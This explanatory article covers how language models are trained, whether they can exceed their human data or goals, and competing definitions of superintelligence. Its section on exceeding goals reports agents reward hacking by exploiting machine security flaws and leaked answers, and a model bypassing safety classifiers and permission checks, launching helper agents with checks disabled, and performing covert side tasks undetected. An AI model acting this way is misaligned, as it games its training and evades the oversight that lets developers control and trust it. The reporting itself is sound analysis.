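# Can AI exceed the human data and goals it is trained on?

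## How AI systems learn from people, and what it would mean to exceed them

ChatGPT, Claude and most other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are built on large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. These models learn first by predicting text, most of which people wrote, and then from rewards that people define. Because so much of this training depends on people, researchers disagree about how far the systems' abilities can exceed what people know and can do. They also disagree about whether such systems can come to pursue anything beyond the tasks people give them.

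The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. All of them depend on deep learning, in which the developer uses a great deal of computation to adjust a program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. The developer does not write out rules for the program. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

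### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous body of text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces a penalty called log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1.

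Log loss rewards a model for matching what people write, even when they are wrong. Suppose that 70% of the people who complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" write Canberra and 30% write Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 0.9 is closer to the truth but has a higher loss, 0.76. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 0.7, unless something earlier in the text, such as the layout of a geography textbook, indicates what kind of writer produced it. For this reason, researchers often treat pretraining as a form of imitation learning, which means learning to produce what a demonstrator would produce. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

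A setting called temperature governs how the model turns its probabilities into an answer. At temperature 1, it samples from them unchanged, so it answers "Sydney" three times in ten. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. At 0.5, the model answers "Canberra" about 84% of the time, and near 0 it nearly always gives its most probable answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 therefore raises accuracy on this question from 70% to almost 100%, without the model learning anything new.

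Most, but not all, of the text in pretraining comes from people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers all of that model's training, lists web pages, material from partner organisations, conversations with users of its products and examples that experienced professionals made to represent office work. It also lists synthetic data, meaning text and other material that the company's earlier models generated. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes pretraining data that includes records of tool use from the developers' own trial-and-error training runs. DeepSeek filters out the output of weaker models on the grounds that it mostly rewords existing information. Synthetic text still depends a good deal on people, because the models that wrote it learned from human writing. A record of tool use is somewhat different because it can contain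 text that nobody wrote, such as the result of running a program.

A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers next tune it on human examples and ratings. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with good answers and train it with the same log loss as before. For ratings, people compare two answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then uses its scores in reinforcement learning (RL). RL is training by trial and error, in which the model produces outputs, each output is scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, that it hires workers to select preferred answers and to try to provoke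 bad ones. It also trains the model towards a written "constitution" that sets out the values it should show. At this stage people supply the examples, the ratings and the standard of good behaviour, while the answers they compare can come from the model itself. Developers also shape behaviour at other stages. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during RL.

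RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Suppose a model attempts the same programming problem eight times and two attempts pass the tests. Passing attempts score 1 and failing ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (their score minus the average), and the steps in the failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. DeepSeek compares attempts within a group in this way. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them all.

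Here people choose the problems and the checks, and the model attempts the problems. An attempt that passes may use a method that no person has used. The choice of problems is now partly automatic too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system for verifying the result. For coding tasks, DeepSeek starts from the work sessions of employees and partners and from public software projects. AI agents then pick a starting point, write the tests, attempt the task and inspect it for errors and loopholes. People still provide the raw material and decide what makes a task good, which for DeepSeek means difficult and correct.

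Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the training stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when models are used. An argument based only on how pretraining works therefore explains less and less of how current models are made.

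After training, the developer deploys the model, usually with its parameters fixed. The model often runs as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards an outcome, using tools and observing the results. An agent repairing software might run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. People supply the request, the tools and the permissions, but the error message comes from the computer. Agents can also read sensors or laboratory instruments, so they can work from facts that nobody has written down.

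### Three senses of exceeding human data

Suppose a developer trains a model on the written answers of a thousand doctors. Someone who says the model exceeds those doctors may mean one of three different things.

The weakest claim is that an AI model is faster, broader or more reliable than any one of the people it learned from. A heart specialist may know little about skin disease, and gets tired at the end of a shift. The model can answer questions on both subjects within seconds, at any hour, and a hospital can run thousands of copies of it. Genewein and colleagues list similar advantages, including reading speed, memory and exact copying, and argue that they grow with more computing power. But breadth depends on who writes about each subject in the training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the mechanism skill selection. They prove that,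 with two experts, it can work only if the one who is better on a question also tends to be more likely to write about it. If heart specialists wrote about skin disease as often as dermatologists did, the dermatologists' better answers would be no more common in the data than the heart specialists' answers. Even when selection works, the model's answer about a rash may be no better than a good dermatologist's.

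A stronger claim is that the model outperforms the best contributor at a task. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the model having a higher average test score than the best expert who produced its training data. Suppose all thousand doctors diagnose the same set of chest X-rays, and they are right 70% of the time on average, while the best of them is right 85% of the time. At temperature 1 the model will also be right about 70% of the time, because its probabilities are an average of the doctors' answers, and an average cannot be higher than its highest member. (The proof assumes that every doctor is equally likely to have answered any given case.) Near temperature 0 the model gives the most common answer, as a majority vote would. If the doctors make their mistakes independently, a vote among a thousand of them is almost always right, and the model beats the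 best doctor.

The same thing has happened with real models outside the thought experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the games of chess players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at low temperature the models played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. Whether a model exceeds people also depends on the test. On an exam that mixes every medical speciality, the broad model from the previous case could outscore all thousand doctors without improving on the relevant specialist's answer to any question.

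The third claim is that the model finds something no person knew. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model that had learned from a thousand of those doctors would have given the same explanation, and lowering its sampling temperature would only have made it repeat the error more consistently. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. A model that had identified the bacterium before they did would have exceeded the doctors it learned from, because a vote among those doctors could not have produced the discovery.

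A model can also combine facts that different people know, which goes beyond taking a vote but falls short of a discovery. One doctor may know that a drug lowers a certain hormone, and another that the hormone feeds a certain tumour. A model that combines the two facts arrives at a treatment neither doctor had thought of. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. It still relies on knowledge the contributors hold between them, whereas the ulcer bacterium was in nobody's answers and was found through biopsies and laboratory cultures. A model could obtain such evidence by using tools, or by trial and error with a way to check the results, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The clearest candidates for AI discoveries so far come from mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

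### Exceeding goals

All three claims are about capability, or what a system can do. Whether a system also pursues outcomes outside its assigned task, meaning what the developer, operator or user asked for, is a separate question about motivation. Motivation here means a stable tendency to bring about some outcome across varied situations, including ones where nobody asked for it. A system can have motivation in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

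A model's capability can exceed the human data while its goals remain the ones people gave it. The doctors' model might identify the cause of a disease because a researcher asked it to, report the result and stop there. A model can also acquire a goal no one gave it without exceeding human capability. Suppose the model is a worse diagnostician than the average doctor, and that raters tended to prefer reassuring answers during tuning. It may learn a tendency to reassure that persists when a surgeon asks for the blunt odds of survival. No one assigned it the goal of reassuring people, and pursuing that goal takes no unusual skill. An unassigned goal will usually do limited damage in a weak system, which is one reason why people who worry about goals also follow capability closely.

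Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend, is harder to classify. DeepSeek's engineers frequently saw their agents attempt it during RL. Some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the machines they ran on, and some obtained answers that had leaked through software distribution servers. This took considerable skill, but the agents were still pursuing the score their developers had set, so the behaviour does not by itself show that they had goals of their own. It does show that a score can fail to capture what developers intend, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

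Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its account of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It says the model is better at mathematical and scientific reasoning than its predecessors. While monitoring internal use, the company also found rare cases, under 0.01% of the completions it monitored, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic judges that these actions served the user's task and not an independent goal. If that is right, the model became more capable without developing goals it wasn't assigned. But the judgement rests on the company's own monitoring, and Anthropic also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which makes a clean monitoring record weaker evidence that the model has no such goals.

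### Where the views part

Researchers can accept this description of training and still disagree about whether training adds abilities that were absent from the data. RL might build new skills step by step, or it might only make the model produce more often what the base model could already produce occasionally by chance. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", where systems that learn mainly from human concepts cannot form new ones from raw observation. Researchers also disagree about whether AI has already found new ideas. A correct proof of an open problem is a new result, but they may disagree about whether the ideas in it are new or a skilful combination of old ones.

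Researchers also disagree about whether people still add anything. DeepSeek's automatic production of tasks starts from the work of its employees, and it is unclear whether that reliance is permanent or temporary. The answer affects whether superintelligence, roughly an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, would be a machine or a system of people and machines together. The last dispute is about whether agents act on goals of their own. Some researchers think reward hacking is just clumsy obedience to a badly written score. Others see it as an early form of a tendency that could persist after the score is gone. Telling the two apart requires watching what agents do when nobody has set them a task or is scoring them.

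## What researchers mean by superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence compare an AI system with people. They differ over which people the system must outperform, on how many tasks and by how wide a margin. A system that outperforms any single chemist may still achieve less than a large chemical company, so it can be superintelligent by one definition and not by another. A few researchers define intelligence mathematically instead of by comparison with people.

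### Smarter than any person

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), describing an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person in "all the intellectual activities" that people carry out. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any engineer. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process. Good's argument also assumes that after each improvement, another is still achievable.

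The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely quoted definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's wording, "virtually all" allows for a few exceptions. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made the comparison with the best human brains and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. It left open what the system was made of and whether it was conscious, but it excluded companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

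By 2014 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could consist of many minds. He distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Today's companies and universities fall short by definition, because they are among the existing systems.
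- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The words "in practice" matter, because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation by hand.

These forms suit different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed can look up a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel may finish only a little sooner than one. A collective does better on work that divides into parts, though its members lose time communicating. Bostrom argued that each form could eventually create the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately achieve. His general definition is incomplete for the speed form, because a fast system may do no better than an ordinary person who has had long enough to think. Whether it "greatly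 exceeds" people then depends on whether the task has a time limit.

### Intelligence as a score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence without reference to people, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a number of rounds and change its guess.

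An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is its expected reward added up over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million. The environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits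 the evidence.

The score depends heavily on breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays one complicated game superbly but gets little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. That program would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it gets some reward in almost any environment with a regular pattern.

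AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment and that simpler ones are more probable. After each observation, it revises those probabilities, considers every future that the remaining environments allow, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The score is a weighted average across environments, so AIXI can still lose in particular ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who hands over a ten-dollar note whenever a player says yes, except in the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player would have learned by then to say yes and would die, while a player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

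Nobody can compute the score or build AIXI. Both depend on K(μ), and no program can find the shortest description of every environment. It would have to check all the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no general method can identify in advance which ones will stop. Even if K(μ) were known, AIXI would take impractically long to survey possible futures. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist, and they improve with more computing power. But according to Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

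The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more technical problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually ignore, but twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in this one. The measure is also limited as a definition of superintelligence, because it ranks agents on a continuous scale with no threshold where superintelligence begins.

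Hector Zenil of King's College London has used related mathematics to build a test that researchers can run. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defined superintelligence as flawlessly abstracting the key features of data and flawlessly predicting whatever can be predicted, a standard he said people cannot meet. His test, SuperARC, measures intelligence as the ability to find a short program that reproduces data and predicts what comes next. Given the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, a good answer is a program that prints the square numbers, which predicts 36. A program that prints only those five numbers reproduces the data but doesn't predict the next number.

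Zenil's team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models. The models generally failed to get beyond the second kind of answer, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones, which the team took as a sign that developers were training for human-style exams. The tests predate April 2025, so the results are out of date. Zenil told Nautilus in June 2026 that the case for pattern matching and more data had turned out stronger than he expected, though he stressed that the systems now solving old mathematical problems combine language models with symbolic tools. His definition also shares a difficulty with AIXI. A test can show that a system missed a short program the researchers know about, but no finite test can show that a system is flawless.

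### Smarter than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues borrow the idea of a continuous scale from Legg and Hutter and mark points on it by comparison with people. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs roughly as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, so programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at a single game, do not qualify. A system that matched human experts on all tasks without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI.

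To make the upper bar concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group and work about ten times faster. If the group had 20,000 members, the ASI would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of work in about one year. On a task where one brilliant person would do better than any committee, the ASI is compared with that person. A collective could also count as a single ASI, such as millions of copies of a model working together. This bar is much higher than Bostrom's, and it gives some support to the view that human intelligence was already collective before AI.

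The comparison limits people to 2010 technology because better tools keep raising what people can do. An engineer with a laptop can check a bridge design in an afternoon, when the same work would once have taken an office weeks. If people could use any tool available, each advance in AI would raise the standard for the next system. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. Fixing the technology at 2010 prevents this, but nobody can carry out the resulting comparison. Researchers would have to estimate what the imaginary experts could have achieved, perhaps from the record of a real field.

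Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Suppose a system solves 80% of a set of research problems alone and 90% with human help. It might outperform every unaided research group in the world and still not qualify as superintelligent, because people improve its results. This standard could therefore be considerably higher than the one based on the experts of 2010.

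They decided against this definition partly because its name could mislead. The word "obsolete" conflates whether people can improve the system's answers with whether they are needed to choose the problems. Even if people could add nothing to the system's reasoning, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. This objection is about people's role, so the definition can still be used to measure capability.

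### Campaigns, companies and legislation

Wording outside research papers is looser, although more may depend on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until development has strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, refers instead to "most cognitive tasks". A system that excelled at science and law but was poor at teaching children could meet the press release's description but not the statement's.

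"All humans" is ambiguous too, since it could mean each person separately or everyone combined. In *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave CBS News an example of the second kind, a cluster of AIs "smarter than all of humanity together". He said that this "would certainly count", which leaves room for weaker systems to qualify. It is also hard to say what eight billion people can do together on a given task. They have never coordinated on one problem, and at a task like choosing a chess move, the whole of humanity may be no better than its best player.

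OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, presented in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI assistance, according to The Decoder. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, gives the definition without mentioning assistance. Including assistance makes a large difference, because the humans in the comparison can then improve as their tools do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a system that failed to surpass humans in even one respect. Yet Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* uses the term for a product, a very capable personal agent that each customer would direct.

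Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found that company definitions of AGI are similarly loose, since they do not specify whether the comparison is with the best person, an average one or someone chosen at random. They regard such definitions as political tools that draw attention to what a company does well and help justify its business model. A definition can also have legal force. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a US bill that would set prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it performs at other tasks. Matching people is close to what most researchers call AGI, so the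 bill's first test sets a much lower threshold than Bostrom's or DeepMind's definition.

### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that is far better than the leading specialist at nearly every cognitive task, from diagnosing rare diseases to drafting treaties. The laboratory gives it a year to design a battery that stores ten times as much energy as today's batteries. It gets about as far as 500 good engineers would, which is well short of what 20,000 experts could do in a decade. It also relies too heavily on certain chemical simulations. Engineers who work with the system catch the resulting errors and produce better designs than it does alone. Engineers who work with an older AI model produce worse designs than the new system does alone.

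This system is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. It does not meet the definition of Genewein and colleagues, because a large research field would still do better. That could change without any improvement to the underlying model. If the laboratory could afford to run thousands of copies, and they cooperated well, the collection might outperform the 20,000 experts. OpenAI's definition gives no clear answer. The system qualifies if people may use only the older model, because it beats them, but not if they may use the system itself, because they then beat it.

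### Where current systems stand

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

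That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but the benchmark's bar is far below superintelligence. An agent succeeds by equalling one hired professional, so even a score of 100% would not establish that it was better than the best people, let alone a research field. The score does not measure how quickly the agent finishes. The projects are also limited to work that a freelancer can do remotely, which excludes physical work and anything on the scale of a decade of research by a large organisation. Because a person has already completed every project, the index cannot detect a system doing something that no person could.

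Liam Price, an amateur researcher, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about certain sets of numbers. According to Nautilus, the model supplied the main logical step, which leading mathematicians then verified. A person and an AI system achieved this together on one problem, whereas DeepMind's definition requires a system to outperform humans by itself, reliably and on virtually all tasks. A model that falls short of one professional on more than half of a set of freelance projects meets neither this definition nor Bostrom's. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, went further in September, telling CBS News that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

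Fable 5.2 is harder to rule out under the American bill's definition. It matches or outperforms a paid professional on about two projects in five, and a court would have to decide whether those projects count as "a broad range of domains or tasks".

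## The view that imitation sets a ceiling

Some researchers argue that a system cannot get far past people if it learns only by copying them or by winning their approval. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make the best-known case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They still expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning from the results of their own actions.

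### What human data leaves out

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently. But they argue that existing data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in objects, one trained 1,000 years ago by the will of God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that cannot do the same will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

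The argument that imitation sets a ceiling is stronger for discoveries that need new evidence, such as the cause of stomach ulcers, than for theorems, which follow from axioms that mathematicians have already written down. A system that has read the axioms needs a way to search for a proof and a way to check it, but it may not need new observations. Even when the correct answer is missing from the training data, a model can sometimes do better than its sources, because combining many people's answers can produce a more accurate answer than the best individual one.

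People usually rate a model's proposals before anyone has tried them. Silver and Sutton's second argument is that rewards based on this "prejudgement" usually put "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Suppose a developer in 1980 had trained a model to treat ulcers, and the model suggested antibiotics in one answer out of a hundred. Doctors who blamed stomach acid would have scored that answer low, and training would have made it rarer. If the reward had depended on which patients were free of ulcers a year later, the answer would have scored well and training would have made it more common.

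They call a reward grounded when it comes from the consequences of an action, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's approval of the recipe isn't grounded, because the expert is guessing how the cake will turn out.

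A judge often sets a higher ceiling than a demonstrator. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a weak chess player can see who has been checkmated. In such cases a human rating works almost as well as a grounded reward. The ceiling is lowest where a better strategy looks worse to the judge and its results take years to appear, as they can in medicine or public policy. Human judgment limits models much less in coding and mathematics, because developers already train them there with test suites and proof checkers.

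Silver and Sutton want to keep people involved. In one design they sketch, a user asks for help getting fitter, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction then corrects the reward if it starts to favour the wrong thing. In this way, a little human data could direct a large amount of independent learning. They believe today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for such learning, and they cite the game-playing program AlphaZero and the theorem prover AlphaProof as early examples.

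### How small errors compound

Long before language models became widespread, robotics researchers worried that an imitator might not even match its demonstrator. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. If a car learns from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. When the car drifts there, it is in a situation it never trained on, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

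Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. In situations that the expert visits, let ε₁ be the chance that the learner chooses differently from the expert at step 1, ε₂ the chance at step 2, and so on. Let ε be the average of these chances.

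By step t, the chance that the learner has already left the expert's path is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ. While it stays on the path, it pays the same cost as the expert. Once it leaves, the training guarantees nothing, so it may pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up the extra cost over all T steps gives

$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

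where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T appears because there are T chances to go wrong, and the other because a single mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Some tasks are this unforgiving, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The paper introduces DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached. The learner also trains on those answers, which give the car its missing examples of steering back from the edge. If the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the extra error grows in proportion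 to T instead of T². The method worked in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who is available throughout training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the problem is often much smaller when the learner trains with log loss, the penalty that developers use in pretraining. The older analysis counts mistakes step by step. A given number of demonstrations then guarantees a certain error rate per step, and longer demonstrations do not improve the guarantee. Log loss adds up along a sequence, and the total depends on the probability that the model gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Keeping the total low therefore limits the chance that the learner leaves the path at any point. Ignoring constant factors, the two bounds on extra cost are

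$$\text{older: } \frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{log loss: } \frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner could represent. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Suppose there are enough demonstrations to make log|Π|/n equal to 0.001. For a task of 100 steps, the older bound gives an extra cost of 10 and the newer one gives 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first figure and doubles the second.

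The better result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Language models do use the same parameters at every step, but the people they learn from vary, since two writers rarely finish a paragraph alike. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the learner's shortfall as a share of the available reward. Their small tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

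Compounding error is therefore weak support for a ceiling. Even when severe, it explains only why an imitator might do worse than the people it learned from. Removing the errors would not by itself make the system better than those people, because a perfect copy would do exactly as well as they do.

### Copying actions without their causes

Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner can see everything the expert used to make a decision. Human writing often leaves that information out. A radiologist writes "the fracture has healed" after looking at an X-ray, but a model trained on the report may have only the sentence.

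In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game to show what can go wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model that watches many rounds, without seeing what the expert was told, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

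This is a perfect prediction about the expert. But suppose the model now plays by copying the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its choice as if the expert had made it, which would mean the prize is inside, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. It can also happen in conversation, when a model randomly generates the claim that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then treats that claim as evidence about the menu.

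The solution is to treat the model's own actions differently from its observations. When someone else opens box 1, that is evidence about where the prize is. When the model opens it at random, that is what statisticians call an intervention, written do(a), and it reveals nothing about the hidden arrangement. The two calculations are

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a)) = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12$$

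The second one averages over both arrangements, because the choice has not ruled out either. This correction requires knowing what caused what, and a record of the expert's actions and results may not be enough to work that out.

Ortega and colleagues warn that asking a model for the sort of actions that led to a high score does not solve the problem in general. In the box game, every recorded choice led to a prize, so a model asked for a winning choice still picks a random box with the same false confidence. The problem disappears when the model can see what the expert saw, and it shrinks when the context makes the hidden facts obvious. An agent that opens the X-ray file before it writes the report is much better placed than one that only copies reports. Genewein and colleagues list self-delusion among the problems that might require major changes to current methods, though they note that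 it has lessened somewhat in newer models.

### The abstraction barrier

A more radical version of the view is the abstraction barrier, the idea that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. Genewein and colleagues, who credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but whose science is limited to what people knew before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this account, current models inherit concepts such as force and recombine them very well, but cannot discover them from scratch.

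If imitation does set a ceiling, high benchmark scores are a poor guide to future progress. They would show that models are mastering what people already know, and progress could slow sharply once models reach the limits of that knowledge. To go further, a system would have to form useful concepts from raw data and test them against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues point out that this would tie its progress to the speed of experiments, since a faster computer cannot speed up a chemical reaction.

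However, the model in the thought experiment lacks both later concepts and the observations that led people to them. No scholar in 1600 could have reached general relativity by reading alone either. Newton relied on astronomers' measurements of the planets, and Einstein on a further two centuries of physics. A fairer comparison would give the model instruments and let it build on its own results for many generations. Researchers have begun to train models only on texts from before a chosen date, which tests part of the idea.

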